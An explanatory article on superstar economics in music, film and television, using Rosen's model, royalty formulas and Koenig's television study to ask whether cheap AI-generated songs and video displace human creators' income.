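# Winner-take-all markets for creative work, and whether cheap generated output replaces the best human work in music, film and television

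## What is a winner-take-all market, and how do music, film and television make money?

In a winner-take-all market, a few sellers take most of the revenue, and reward depends more on rank than on absolute quality. Music, film and television are the usual examples. Of the many people who record songs or make films each year, a handful reach a mass audience and most earn little. Software can now produce a song, and increasingly a stretch of video, for almost nothing. Musicians, studios and economists disagree about how this will affect the people at the top of these markets and the much larger number below them.

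The economists Robert Frank and Philip Cook popularised the term "winner-take-all market" in the 1990s. Their encyclopedia entry *Winner-Take-All Society* contrasts such markets with a factory that pays by the piece, where a worker who assembles 101 widgets earns 1 percent more than a colleague who assembles 100. *Winner-Take-All Markets* (Frank and Cook, 2013) describes entertainment as a contest in which thousands compete for a few big prizes and pay depends more on rank than on productivity. When small differences in talent or quality lead to large differences in audience and income, economists call it the superstar effect, after a 1981 paper by Sherwin Rosen.

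Ormerod points out in *The economics of superstars* that Taylor Swift has become a billionaire while most people in the music industry earn less than the national average, and doubts that Swift is a thousand times better than a performer who makes a million. For film, *Economic returns of research* reports that *Jurassic Park* earned more than $868 million in 1993, *The Fugitive* came second with $349 million, and the film in hundredth place earned about $23 million. The top film earned about two and a half times as much as the second and almost forty times as much as the hundredth.

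### Costly first copies, uncertain hits and scarce hours

A film or recording costs a lot to make, but each further viewing or play adds only a small, constant cost. Bakker (2012), in *Sunk costs and the dynamics of creative industries*, treats the cost of the first copy as sunk, meaning that a producer pays it once and cannot recover it by leaving the business. Producers choose how much to sink, and Bakker finds that they have often tried to outspend one another in what the chapter calls quality races. Fixed costs also limit variety. Tastes differ, so ideally each viewer would have a separate film, but nobody can afford to make that many. Generators affect this limit because they lower the cost of the first copy.

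Joint consumption means that any number of people can use one performance or recording at little extra cost to the seller. Ormerod compares a film on Netflix with the last bunch of bananas on a market stall. Once a customer takes the bananas, none are left for the next, but ten people or ten million can watch the film at practically the same cost. Unlike a recording, a concert can get crowded, which limits how many people one performer can serve well. Schulze observes in *Superstars* that a football stadium is a worse place to hear music than a medium-sized hall.

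Nobody can be sure what a finished work is worth until the public has seen it. Caves (2006), in *Organization of Arts and Entertainment Industries*, calls this the "nobody knows" property, a phrase borrowed from the screenwriter William Goldman. The uncertainty is so expensive because it lasts until the producer has spent all the money. Studios still pay for forecasts, and Caves thinks they are right to, because even a slight improvement in telling good projects from bad ones is worth a great deal. People in the trade roughly agree on who is good. They sort actors, directors and writers into an A-list and a B-list, which they keep revising, but an A-list cast does not guarantee a hit.

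Consuming a work also takes time, so its full price per unit of quality includes the value of that time as well as the money price. A dull two-hour film therefore has a high full price even when it is free to watch. Several mediocre works do not add up to one excellent work for the consumer, which economists call imperfect substitution. Frank and Cook apply the same reasoning to surgeons and novelists, because two average ones often cannot replace a gifted one.

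Time spent on an artist or genre also builds consumption capital, which is knowledge from past listening, viewing and talk that makes further consumption more enjoyable. A listener who knows a band's earlier records, and has friends to discuss them with, enjoys the next one more. Schulze stresses the role of friends, because it is easier to find someone to talk to about an artist whom many people already know.

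### How the money reaches creators

Most of the money in recorded music now comes from streaming. Subscribers pay a monthly fee, advertisers pay to reach people who listen for free, and the service passes much of both on to the rights holders. Spotify, the largest service, says it pays out roughly two-thirds of its music revenue. It paid out $11 billion in total in 2025, according to *How Streaming Actually Pays Artists in 2026* on the music site That Eric Alper, and its revenue that year was about $17.2 billion, according to TechRadar's *20 years ago this industry was fighting for survival*.

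A song carries two sets of rights, one in the recording and one in the composition. Of every $100 in streaming revenue, about $30 stays with the service, $56 goes to the recording side (labels, distributors and performers) and $14 goes to the publishing side, according to a 2024 estimate by the consulting firm MIDiA Research, cited in Relix's *Spotify Announce Record-Breaking Royalty Payouts in 2026 Loud & Clear Report*. Songwriters receive 68 percent of the publishing money, or about $9.50. A performer's share depends on the contract. Under a traditional deal, the label keeps the larger share in return for marketing and support, while a musician who pays a distributor only to deliver the files can keep nearly everything after fees.

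Most music streaming services pay pro rata, meaning they divide one royalty pool among tracks in proportion to each track's share of all plays. An artist with 1 percent of a country's streams on Spotify therefore brings in 1 percent of the recording royalties Spotify pays there, regardless of how many people did the listening.

Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero (2025), in *Revenue Sharing at Music Streaming Platforms*, compare this rule with the user-centric method, which splits each subscriber's fee among only the artists that subscriber played. Neither method sets a fixed price per play. Spotify says in *How do artists and songwriters get paid?* that a one-in-a-million share of its plays was worth about $10,000 in 2024. Since April 2024, a track has also needed at least 1,000 plays in the previous twelve months to earn recording royalties on Spotify.

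Film and television have no such common pool. A cinema keeps part of each ticket's price and sends the rest to the distributor, which typically recovers its own costs before the producers receive much. Some leading actors and directors negotiate a percentage. Caves (2003) finds in *Contracts Between Art and Commerce* that deals across the arts commonly share revenue, not profit, and that artists often get an advance. A subscription television service usually pays a production company a fee to make a series or for the right to show an existing one. A larger audience therefore helps the company more in negotiating its next contract than under the current one. Channels funded by advertising pay for programmes by selling their viewers' attention to advertisers, and some online video platforms share advertising revenue with the people who upload videos.

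Musicians earn money from tickets and merchandise at live shows, and streaming formulas don't determine that income. Spotify reports that 74,000 artists sold concert tickets through listings on its service in one recent year.

### Measuring concentration

Suppose ten artists earn 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 5, 10, 25 and 50 thousand dollars a year, for a total of $100,000. The simplest measure of concentration is the share of income that goes to the top earners. Here the top 10 percent is one artist, who earns half the total. When a market has thousands or millions of sellers, researchers more often report the share of the top 1 percent.

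The Gini coefficient uses every income in the list. It is 0 when all earn the same and approaches 1 when one seller out of very many takes everything. With $n$ incomes $x_i$ in order from lowest to highest, the formula is

$$G = \frac{2\sum_{i=1}^{n} i\,x_i}{n\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i} - \frac{n+1}{n}$$

For the ten artists the sum of rank times income is 882, so $G = 1764/1000 - 1.1$, or about 0.66.

Both measures depend on which artists they include. If ten newcomers join the list with generated songs that nobody plays, the existing artists earn as much as before, but the Gini coefficient rises to 0.83, and the top 10 percent, now two artists, hold 75 percent of the money instead of 50. A rise in measured concentration after many new uploads may mean only that the list includes more artists who earn little or nothing.

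Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed when very large values are far more common than in a bell curve. *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* (2026) treats the Pareto distribution as the standard model for fields with superstar outcomes, such as bestselling novels. In this model, the share of works that earn more than $x$ is proportional to $x^{-\alpha}$, and a smaller $\alpha$ means a heavier tail.

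For Hollywood, *Economic returns of research* puts the exponent at about 1.55. *Nurturing Breakthroughs* (2007), which credits the finding to Sornette and Zajdenweber, rounds it to 1.5 and adds that the distribution of the top 100 films stayed stable over twenty years. At 1.5, a film that passes any given revenue has about a 1 in 32 chance of earning ten times as much. The variance is infinite, so a single *Jurassic Park* can shift an average that seemed settled after years of data. If an entire market followed this curve, the top 1 percent of works would take about 22 percent of revenue and the Gini coefficient would be 0.5. However, the estimate covers only the hundred biggest films of each year and leaves out the failures.

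The long tail is the large number of works that each sell very little, at the opposite end of the market from the hits. When Spotify announced its 1,000-play threshold, it said that tens of millions of tracks had been played between 1 and 1,000 times in the previous year and had earned an average of three cents a month each.

### What generators do and what a song costs

Generated work is a song, video, text or image that an AI model makes mostly from a short instruction. Work that a human makes with some help from AI is AI-assisted. The same product can often be used for both. *Introducing v6* (Shulman, 2026), an announcement by Suno's chief executive, describes a song generator that accepts text, audio, images or video. Users can then ask in ordinary language for a gospel choir in the chorus, or change one word of the lyric without changing the rest. The announcement names Warner Music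 Group, BMG and Believe as partners and pitches the tool to both Grammy winners and first-timers. A producer's song is AI-assisted if they only used Suno to try out a bass line, while a song that someone uploads after typing one sentence is generated work.

Video generators turn a written description or a still image into moving pictures, often with sound. They typically produce short clips, which someone then has to select and join to tell a story.

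A full-length song takes about a minute to generate. In *An Empirical Analysis of AI Slop in Music Streaming*, Wu, Passananti and colleagues (2026) calculated the price per song for someone who uses a subscription's full allowance. On Suno or its competitor Udio, about $100 a year buys roughly 500 songs a month, or 6,000 a year, at less than two cents each. Delivering all 6,000 to streaming services adds at most $26 a year, bringing the total to about two cents a song. Suno's April 2026 prices are similar, at 1.6 cents a song on the $8 monthly plan and 1.2 cents on the $24 plan.

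Generating a song costs two cents, but Suno now limits downloads separately. By October 2026, *¿Cuánto cuesta Suno en 2026?* (Blanco, 2026) listed 20 downloads with the $8 plan and 60 with the $24 plan. If those limits are monthly, as the song credits are, a downloaded song costs 40 cents on either plan. That is twenty times the cost of generating one, but still far less than the cost of an hour in a recording studio. Anyone with a suitable computer can use free models instead. Wu and colleagues identified two, DiffRhythm and ACE-Step, that make complete songs in under a minute on consumer graphics cards.

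### Three kinds of displacement

People who ask whether AI will replace artists may have quite different events in mind.

Direct substitution happens when a consumer chooses a generated work over a particular human work. For example, a student who used to study to a pianist's album puts on generated piano music instead, and the pianist loses those plays. *Dream machine* (2026), an essay on the creative industries, argues that Hollywood and the major record labels invited this by spending years perfecting average work, which AI now produces at near-zero marginal cost. Even if that is right, it applies less to the best work, and a close resemblance between two products does not by itself show that audiences switch. Some people also have a provenance preference, meaning they prefer a work because a human made it, apart from how good it is.

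Dilution is a fall in the revenue or attention each work receives because the number of works grows faster than demand, whatever their quality. It can happen even if no listener leaves an artist. If a royalty pool of $1 million is divided across 100 million plays, a singer with 1 million plays earns $10,000. If generated tracks then add 5 million plays, perhaps from people who leave them on in the background, and subscription income stays the same, the singer still has 1 million plays but earns about $9,520. Direct substitution would instead move some of the singer's own plays to generated songs. If 100,000 plays moved and the total stayed at 100 million, the singer would earn $9,000. Uploads that nobody plays don't reduce anyone's royalties, although they can still clutter searches and recommendations. Spotify cites both the royalty pool and artists' share of attention as reasons for its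 filter against mass uploads.

Studios and labels can replace workers on a production without changing what audiences choose. If a studio generates a crowd scene to hire fewer extras, or a label generates backing vocals instead of hiring session singers, the film or song still competes under the same famous names. Much of the public argument is about this kind of job loss. Ormerod cites a British report, fronted by Baroness Kidron, which warned that AI already puts the jobs of 2.4 million people in the creative sector at risk, but that figure does not measure whether audiences prefer generated films or songs.

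The answers can differ, even for the same recording. A star whose fans never listen to generated songs loses nothing to direct substitution but may lose a few percent of streaming income to dilution. The star may also save money by generating the backing vocals, in which case session singers lose that work. A composer of background piano music could lose listeners, royalties and commissions.

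## Why can a small advantage in quality win most of the market?

Sherwin Rosen's 1981 paper *The Economics of Superstars* asks why the best performers earn so much more than the second best, when most of the audience can barely tell them apart. His answer depends on how readily buyers accept quantity in place of quality, and on how many buyers one seller can serve. Recording let one singer serve far more buyers. As Clement (2002) explains in *Perfectly Competitive Superstars*, a town's best singer had little outside competition until people there could hear Enrico Caruso on the phonograph.

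### The price of quality

Rosen starts with a buyer who wants a service, such as musical entertainment. The amount of service the buyer gets is

$$y = nz$$

where $n$ is the number of units (concerts, say) and $z$ is the quality of each. Ten concerts of quality 6 provide as much service as six concerts of quality 10. The buyer divides an income $I$ between concerts and everything else:

$$I = x + (p + s)n$$

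Here $x$ is spending on everything else, $p$ is the price of a ticket, and $s$ is the value of what the buyer gives up besides the ticket price, mainly an evening of their time. A bad concert takes as long as a good one, so $s$ is the same for both.

Dividing the total cost of a concert by its quality gives the full price of a unit of service:

$$v = \frac{p + s}{z}$$

The budget then becomes $I = x + vy$. Only $v$ matters to the buyer, who goes to whichever performer offers the lowest. A performer with a higher $v$ sells nothing, so all the performers still in business must have the same one. Solving for the ticket price gives the price line:

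$$p(z) = vz - s$$

Suppose $v$ is $3 and a listener's evening is worth $10. A band of quality 5 can charge $5 a ticket, and a band of quality 10 can charge $20. The second band is twice as good and its ticket costs four times as much, but when the value of the evening is included, both bands cost the listener $3 per unit of service. A band of quality 3 could not fill the hall even with free tickets, because its music would be worth only $9 to a listener, less than the evening.

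### From talent to income

The price line is straight, so it cannot by itself explain very large incomes. They arise because better performers also sell more tickets.

In the simplest of Rosen's examples, $s$ is zero and the cost of production rises with the number of tickets. A singer's first concert of the year is easy, but the two-hundredth takes a toll on the voice. Let $q$ be the singer's talent, $m$ the number of tickets sold, and $\frac{c}{2}m^2$ the cost of performing, where $c$ measures how fast that cost rises. The singer chooses $m$ to maximise

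$$vqm - \frac{c}{2}m^2$$

The best choice is $m = vq/c$, which brings in revenue of $v^2q^2/c$. Revenue grows with the square of talent, so twice the talent earns four times as much. With $v$ at $1 and $c$ at one cent, a singer of talent 10 sells 1,000 tickets at $10 for revenue of $10,000, while a singer of talent 20 sells 2,000 tickets at $20 for revenue of $40,000. Half of each singer's revenue goes on costs, so their net incomes also differ by a factor of four.

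Crowding can limit an audience instead, because a fuller hall lowers the quality each listener receives below the singer's talent. A simple way to write this is $z = q - m^b$, where a smaller $b$ means that crowding gets worse more slowly as a large audience grows. If there are no other costs and $s$ is still zero, the singer's best revenue is proportional to

$$q^{\,1 + 1/b}$$

When $b$ is one half, revenue rises with the cube of talent, so a singer with twice the talent earns eight times as much. For example, a singer of talent 30 earns the most with an audience of 400, who each receive quality 10, while a singer of talent 60 earns the most with an audience of 1,600, who each receive quality 20. The second singer charges twice as much per ticket and has four times the audience. When $b$ is one third, a singer with twice the talent has eight times the audience and earns sixteen times as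 much.

As $b$ approaches zero, the exponent grows without limit. That is close to the situation of a recorded song.

### One seller for the whole market

In Rosen's extreme case, pure joint consumption, serving another customer adds no cost or crowding, so a single seller can supply everyone. That seller's income depends on how good the closest competitor is.

Imagine two musicians who each set a price per play, and listeners who will buy $N$ plays in total. The better musician leads the runner-up in quality by a gap $e$. Plays cost nothing to supply, so the runner-up would cut the price almost to zero to win customers. The better musician has to offer listeners an equally low full price. On the price line, a lead of $e$ is worth $ve$ per play, and that is the most the better musician can charge before listeners switch. Over the whole market, this comes to

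$$\text{rent} = N \times v \times e$$

Economists use "rent" for income above what a seller needs to stay in the business. If both musicians must also recover the same recording costs, both prices rise by enough to cover them, and the rent stays at $N$ times $v$ times $e$.

Suppose listeners buy 100 million plays, the time each play takes is worth ten cents, and the runner-up has quality 100. Then $v$ is a tenth of a cent. A musician of quality 101 can charge a tenth of a cent per play and earns a rent of $100,000. At quality 110 the rent is $1 million. With ten times as many listeners, that rent would be $10 million without any change in talent.

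If the two musicians are equally good, $e$ and the rent are both zero. One of them may still serve the entire market, but any price increase would send the listeners to the other. A market can therefore be completely concentrated while its only active seller earns nothing beyond costs.

Ten million generated songs of quality 60 would not change the $1 million rent of the musician of quality 110, whose closest human rival has quality 100. A single generated song of quality 108 would cut that rent to about $185,000, even if every listener stayed with the star. Stars' income depends on how far they are ahead of the next best seller, human or machine, so high concentration in today's market does not protect them.

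The calculation assumes that sellers set their own prices, which musicians on a subscription service do not. Subscribers pay the same fee whichever songs they choose, and every play earns the same amount under pro rata payment. A star with a lead of 2 would keep the same plays and royalties as a star with a lead of 10, but would lose them all if a rival moved slightly ahead. The formula fits better where people negotiate prices, as they do for an actor's fee or the licence to use a song in a film.

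It also ranks all work on a single scale of quality, but tastes differ. A heavy metal fan's second choice is probably another metal band, however good the country singers are. In Moshe Adler's rival theory, popularity explains stardom, and stars need not be more talented than other artists.

Clement describes a model by the economists Michele Boldrin and David Levine in which a market might move towards a single seller as copying gets cheaper. At first, all entertainers gain at the same rate because lower prices broaden the market. Further improvements in copying drive out the least efficient entertainers, until the superstar supplies everyone. In the model, this happens even under perfect competition.

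### Does the theory need mediocre work to be a poor substitute?

Rosen attributes superstar incomes to joint consumption and imperfect substitution. Yet the formula $y = nz$ lets quantity make up for quality. If $s$ is zero, two songs of quality 5 are worth the same to the listener as one of quality 10.

Perri (2014) argues in *Substitution and Superstars* that Rosen's model does not require imperfect substitutes. Total earnings rise faster than talent because better performers produce more. If two singers each had to sell 1,000 tickets, the one with twice the talent would earn exactly twice as much. Rosen anticipated part of this objection, remarking that true indivisibility, where no number of mediocre performances can replace a great one, would only strengthen the result.

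The objection matters when people defend human stars by saying that a thousand mediocre songs do not add up to one great song. That may be true of listeners, but Rosen's equations do not show it. In his model, enough mediocre songs do add up to a great one, and their disadvantage is the time they take to hear.

Perri also offers a separate model of how imperfect substitution could raise pay per unit of work. It suits lawyers and surgeons, who cannot serve a million clients at once. A star succeeds at a task with probability $\sigma$, and a lesser professional with a lower probability $p$. Clients accept a team of lesser professionals only if it is as likely to succeed as the star. The team succeeds if any member does, and the members' chances are independent, so the number of people it needs is

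$$n = \frac{\ln(1-\sigma)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

The team as a whole is worth as much as the star, and its members share the fee. For a star who succeeds 90 percent of the time, Perri's formula gives these results:

| Success rate of each lesser professional | Number needed to match the star | Pay of each, relative to the star |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.4 | 70% |
| 70% | 1.9 | 52% |
| 60% | 2.5 | 40% |
| 50% | 3.3 | 30% |

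The star in the first row has a success rate 12.5 percent higher than the rival's and earns 43 percent more. A better star can also lower everyone else's pay, because it then takes a larger team to match the star. When the star's success rate is 90 percent, a further improvement lowers the others' pay unless each 1 percent rise in that rate raises the star's pay by more than 3.9 percent.

Perri leaves out cases where numbers are limited, such as a football team that can field only eleven players. A listener's time is limited in a similar way. If one generated song in ten were good enough for a listener, and the attempts were independent, it would take about 22 songs to have a 90 percent chance of getting a good one. At two cents each they would cost 44 cents, but at three minutes each, listening to them all would take over an hour. Songs from one generator may also share the same faults,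 in which case further attempts help less than they would if they were independent.

### The arrival of local television

Rosen's theory is hard to test directly because there is no reliable measure of talent. Koenig (2021), in *Technical Change and Superstar Effects*, instead tests its predictions about what happens to incomes when a new technology lets performers reach more people. If the theory is right, the share of very high earners should grow, with the largest growth at the very top. Middle-income jobs should disappear, and some performers should leave the trade.

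American television provided the test. Theatres held between 400 and 12,000 people, while the average television show in 1949 could reach 62,000. Early stations had to film live and close to their antennas, and programmes relayed from elsewhere had poor pictures, so a new station gave local entertainers a much larger audience. This ended in 1956 with the videotape recorder, which let stations everywhere broadcast the same recorded show.

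Koenig used census data from 1940 to 1970 on actors, athletes, dancers, musicians and other entertainers in 722 local labour markets. He compared the change in places that gained a television station with the change over the same years in places that did not, a method called difference-in-differences. The federal regulator had ranked places in advance by fixed characteristics such as population, so a local boom in show business could not make a station open sooner.

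Each local station roughly doubled the share of entertainers who earned enough to be in the top 1 percent of all American workers, from 4 percent to 8 percent. The threshold in 1950 was about $8,050 a year. The number of entertainers between the 95th and 99th percentiles of national pay rose by about half, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. The number between the 25th and 90th percentiles fell, and the share in the lowest-paid jobs grew.

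Television also reduced employment for entertainers in places that could receive a signal but had no station of their own. Employment fell by about 13 percent where a signal was available, though the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 percent to more than 20 percent.

Koenig also estimated how much of local entertainers' income went to the highest paid. The top 10 percent's share grew by about a quarter, the top 1 percent's share grew by 57 percent, and the top 0.1 percent's share nearly doubled. These figures are less certain than the job counts because the census did not record exact pay above a ceiling, so Koenig estimated the missing incomes by assuming a Pareto distribution.

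An unplanned freeze on new stations makes it unlikely that anything other than television caused the changes. In 1948 the regulator discovered an error in its model of how signals travel and stopped issuing licences for four years. Top entertainers in the places next in line for a station made no such gains. Doctors, engineers and managers in the places that did get a station made no such gains either.

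The gains also disappeared once videotape moved production elsewhere. The organist Korla Pandit, who wore a jewelled turban and falsely claimed to be Indian, became a local favourite on the Los Angeles station KTLA. He never became nationally famous, and by the 1960s he was reportedly teaching piano and playing at shopping mall openings.

Television stations mostly hired people who were already successful. About 60 percent of the 1950 television stars Koenig traced had been in the top tenth of earners in 1940, before television, and fewer than 5 percent had been in the bottom tenth. So television seems to have magnified existing differences more than it rewarded a new kind of talent. In an interview for the American Economic Association's *Testing the "superstar hypothesis"* (2023), Koenig said that such effects depend on imperfect substitution, which means that audiences don't accept a lesser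 performer as a full replacement for a better one.

The study is good evidence that wider reach concentrates income. But television let one performance reach more people, while song and video generators make new works cheaper to produce. A human star's recording could already reach the whole world without them. The losses Koenig found in the middle came from competition with better performers who could now reach a larger audience, so they don't show how much performers would lose to a large supply of average work.

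### Who collects the gain

*The Winner Take All Society*, by Frank and Cook, applies this reasoning beyond entertainment to law, finance, fashion and publishing. It argues that technology extends the reach of the most gifted. *Falling Behind*, Frank's 2007 testimony to the US Congress, traces the process back to the printing press, which let relatively few storytellers displace millions of village raconteurs. However, Frank acknowledged in The American Prospect that computerised typesetting had made small print runs of niche books practical, even as celebrity authors' share of total sales grew.

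A star with a large audience gets rich only if employers have to compete for them. In Frank's example, national broadcasts in the 1950s made the best baseball players far more valuable, but a rule called the reserve clause tied each player to one team. Salaries barely grew in real terms until the pitcher Andy Messersmith successfully challenged the clause in 1975, and then they soared.

Koenig found something similar in local television. The share of entertainers with top incomes hardly changed in towns with only one station, but rose sharply where two or more stations competed for them. Towns that the licensing freeze kept from getting a second station looked like the other one-station towns. These estimates are imprecise and rest on few places, but they fit Frank's account. A star's lead over the next best performer sets the most the star can ask for, but how much the star receives depends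 on having another employer to go to.

Frank argues that large prizes also attract more contestants than is best for society. A person who becomes an actor gives up whatever they would have produced in another job. Society gains only if the newcomer is better than everyone already trying, and the chance of that shrinks as the field grows. Frank compares this to school athletics, where the fastest runner among 1,001 pupils is barely faster, on average, than the fastest among 1,000. People still enter because they consider only their own chances and ignore how entering reduces other people's.

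Someone who generates a song with AI gives up a minute and two cents rather than a career, so an extra attempt wastes very little of the maker's time. But it can still reduce everyone else's chance of being heard.

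## Why would anyone pay for better work when generated work is free?

A generated song can cost its maker two cents and its listener nothing, but it still takes three minutes to hear. In Rosen's model, buyers choose the work with the lowest full price. With a money price of $p$ and time worth $s$, a paid work of quality $z_H$ costs $(p+s)/z_H$ per unit of quality. A free generated work of quality $z_G$ and the same length costs $s/z_G$. The free work is at least as good a bargain when

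$$\frac{z_G}{z_H} \ge \frac{s}{p+s}$$

This break-even rule is derived from Rosen's model, not from studies of real audiences. It assumes that viewers can put a number on quality, which nobody can do for films. The thresholds below are therefore better for comparing kinds of purchases than for predicting when anyone will switch.

### A film, a rental and a song

The average American cinema ticket costs $16.30 in 2026, according to a figure cited in *Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). *The Value of Time in the United States* (Goldszmidt, List and colleagues, 2020) estimated from field experiments that Americans value an hour at roughly $19. Rounding that to $20, a two-hour film uses $40 of the viewer's time. Adding the ticket brings the total to $56.30, so the threshold is 40/56.30, or about 71 percent.

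This viewer would be indifferent between the cinema film and a free generated film with 71 percent of its quality. To get as much from generated films as from one cinema film, the viewer would have to watch about 1.4 of them, which takes 2 hours 49 minutes, and the extra 49 minutes are worth the $16.30 saved on the ticket. The quality threshold rises with the value of the viewer's time, from 38 percent for a student who values an hour at $5 to 86 percent for a lawyer who values an hour at $50.

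A film that costs $5 to rent at home has a threshold of 40/45, or 89 percent. The threshold rises as the price of the human work falls, because a free rival then saves the viewer less money.

On a flat-fee subscription service, a generated song has to be at least as good as a human one for a listener to have reason to choose it. The subscriber has already paid the monthly fee, so either song takes three minutes and no extra money, and even a slightly worse song is a worse use of that time, however little it cost to make. The same is true of a series on a subscription television service. Cheap production gives the audience no price advantage on these services, where most people now listen to music and much of the viewing takes place.

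### Who keeps the saving

At first, the producer keeps the savings from cheap generation. Under pro rata payment, a track with a million plays earns the same royalty whether it cost two cents or $8,000 to make. That profit attracts other people with generators, who will keep uploading as long as they expect another track to earn more than it costs. The plays then spread over more tracks, so each one earns less profit, while listeners still pay the same fee.

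The platform can keep the saving if it owns generated tracks or buys them at a discount. A streaming service normally keeps about $30 of every $100 in revenue. If a tenth of all plays went to tracks it owned, and its contracts let it keep those tracks' share of the royalties, it would keep $37.

Subscribers benefit only if fees fall, and there is little pressure to cut them now. Spotify reached 306 million paying subscribers in the third quarter of 2026 while its revenue grew 16 percent (Cobb, 2026, *Spotify Hits 306 Million Premium Subscribers as Revenue Grows 16%*). A price war would also hurt musicians who had lost no plays, because a 10 percent cut in fees, with no new subscribers, would shrink the royalty pool by 10 percent.

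*Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a platform that sells two creators' work alongside a generator trained on that work, as the stock-photo sites Shutterstock and Adobe Stock do. The platform charges exactly what consumers are willing to pay for generated work, so they gain nothing from buying it. This result holds only if there is one such platform, because a rival with an equally good generator would undercut its price.

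### Music in the background

Rosen shows that buyers whose time is worth little choose less talented sellers. In the earlier example, a band of quality 5 at $5 and a band of quality 10 at $20 were equally good value to a listener whose evening was worth $10. If the evening is worth only $4, the ticket and the evening together cost $1.80 per unit of quality for the weaker band and $2.40 for the better one. If the evening is worth $20, the better band is better value, at $4 per unit compared with $5.

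Someone who plays piano music while answering email gives it very little attention, so $s$ is small even if the music runs all day. But a small $s$ does not lower the threshold for choosing between two songs on a subscription service, because $p$ is zero there and the rule then gives 100 percent for any $s$.

Background listening differs because a bad choice matters little. If an hour of half-heard music takes attention worth $1, and the music is 90 percent as good as the alternative, the listener loses about 11 cents' worth of enjoyment. A minute spent finding something better is worth 33 cents at $20 an hour, so the listener leaves on whatever is playing. An attentive listener would lose $2.22 over the same hour and so has good reason to skip. The service therefore largely decides what people hear in the background, and it may consider what each track costs.

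The listener could also cancel the subscription and use free generated music. A $12 monthly fee spread over 30 hours comes to 40 cents an hour. For the attentive listener, cancelling makes sense only if the free music is at least 98 percent as good (20/20.40). For the background listener, the threshold is 71 percent (1/1.40). For a café owner who pays to license recorded music but hardly listens to it, the threshold is close to zero.

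### Search, variety and personal taste

The rule assumes that both works are equally easy to find. If it takes 20 minutes to find a watchable generated film, the time cost of the free option rises from $40 to $46.67, and the threshold against the cinema rises from 71 to 83 percent. A listener who skips through generated songs for a minute to find a three-minute one needs it to be a third better than a familiar song that takes no searching. By contrast, an extra hour travelling to and from the cinema lowers the threshold to 52 percent.

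Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock*, treat the search problem as a kind of pollution. In their model, every purchase, whether of human or generated work, carries the same penalty, which grows with the volume of generated work on the market. The penalty does not change which kind a consumer prefers, but it can lead some to buy neither. If consumers are sensitive enough to the clutter, they end up worse off even though prices have fallen. Zhang and Zhang vary that sensitivity but do not measure it. A uniform penalty also seems too pessimistic for stars, since a fan who types in a singer's name does not have to search through the clutter.

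The desire for variety helps generated work somewhat. Listeners get tired of even the best song, whereas in Rosen's formula they would never play another. A decent new song can be more welcome than a masterpiece on its fiftieth play. But there are already more human songs than anyone could hear in a lifetime, so generated work adds useful variety mainly where the cost of a first copy has kept people from making much, such as a drama series in a language with few speakers.

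The rule is harder to apply to works tailored to one person, because consumers judge them on fit as well as quality. In a model by Luo and colleagues, consumers' tastes lie along a line with a creator at each end, and a work's value to a consumer, before the price, is its quality minus the distance between the consumer's taste and the creator's style. Generated work matches each consumer's taste exactly, so nothing is subtracted from its quality. Suppose the two creators have qualities of 0.5 and 0.7 and the generator has 0.65. For a consumer who is 0.2 away from the better creator, that creator's work is worth 0.5 and the generated work is worth 0.65. With these qualities, generated work makes up 97.5 percent of sales in the version of the model where the platform must share its revenue from generated work with the creators.

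That is an extreme result, and it relies on consumers getting exactly what they want without effort. When Luo and colleagues assume that prompting takes enough work, buyers return to the human creators. Many personalised works also have no human recording to displace. A generated birthday song about a friend might replace one commissioned from a songwriter, but more often there would have been no song at all. The friend's colleagues are also unlikely to know the song, so it builds little of the shared consumption capital that makes famous music enjoyable to talk about.

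### Making a song for its own sake

Rosen counts time as a cost, but people who make songs with a generator may enjoy the time they spend. If that pleasure is worth more to them than the time, the song is worth making even if it turns out poor. Suno's chief executive, Mikey Shulman, makes a similar claim in *Suno's Mikey Shulman*, an interview published by the investment firm Sequoia Capital. According to the interview, 90 percent of Suno's daily users make something, and Shulman compares the activity to gaming more than to Spotify.

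Better evidence comes from Conlon and Schwardmann, who had participants design short computer games by instructing an AI coding agent. Of the participants, 71.5 percent would pay for a personal link to their own game, and 81 percent would pay to have it posted where other participants could play it. They offered real money, up to a dollar.

An analysis of 123,000 songs generated by more than 32,000 users found that nearly half had never been played and 97 percent had fewer than 50 plays. The AI music company Neume published it as a press release, *Analysis of 123,000 AI-generated songs reveals a creation-consumption paradox* (2026), so the interpretation that users don't mind the lack of plays is partly marketing. But O'Brien's *Nobody wants to tell me why they only listen to their own* describes members of Suno's Reddit forum who listen almost exclusively to songs they generated themselves,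 though people who post there are hardly typical listeners.

An hour spent making songs may replace an hour of games or television as easily as an hour of music. If it replaces an hour on Spotify and the person keeps subscribing, the royalty pool stays the same size but is divided among fewer plays. The musicians that person would have played lose money, and other musicians gain slightly. Musicians as a group lose royalties only if the person cancels or the homemade songs attract plays on Spotify. Besides limiting downloads, Suno has introduced watermarking and fingerprinting to stop people flooding the streaming services, according to TechRadar's *'Great music is made by people'*.

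### As generated work gets better

The break-even rule also gives the highest price a human work can charge once a free rival exists:

$$p_{\max} = s\left(\frac{z_H}{z_G} - 1\right)$$

For the two-hour film, the limits are as follows:

| Quality of the free generated film, relative to the human film | Highest ticket price the human film can charge |
|---|---|
| 50% | $40.00 |
| 71% | $16.30 |
| 80% | $10.00 |
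| 90% | $4.44 |
| 95% | $2.11 |
| 100% | $0 |

At 50 percent, the generated film has no effect, because competition among human films already keeps the price at $16.30. Above 71 percent, the human film has to cut its price to keep its audience. Liu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Information Synthesis and Content Polarization*, derive the same sequence in a model of news and reviews. As the AI becomes more reliable, it first has no effect, then forces sellers to cut prices though no customers switch to it, and finally takes customers from them. Their model covers information that people use to make decisions, so it applies only roughly to entertainment.

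As long as generated work is below average, attentive audiences have no reason to choose it. But it lowers the income of people who make background music or sell cheap custom work to clients who won't listen closely. Any extra background plays also dilute the royalties of every musician on a streaming service, including the stars.

When generated work reaches the average, musicians of average quality or below start to lose attentive listeners as well. Musicians slightly above average keep their plays on a subscription service, where being better is enough, but they can lose money where they set their own prices. Suppose each point of quality above the free alternative lets a band earn $1,000 from an album that costs $8,000 to record. If generated albums have quality 50, a band of quality 55 earns $5,000, which is $3,000 less than it spent. Only bands of quality 58 or higher cover their costs.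 Human rivals had to recover the same recording costs, which kept everyone's prices up, but generators have almost no such costs.

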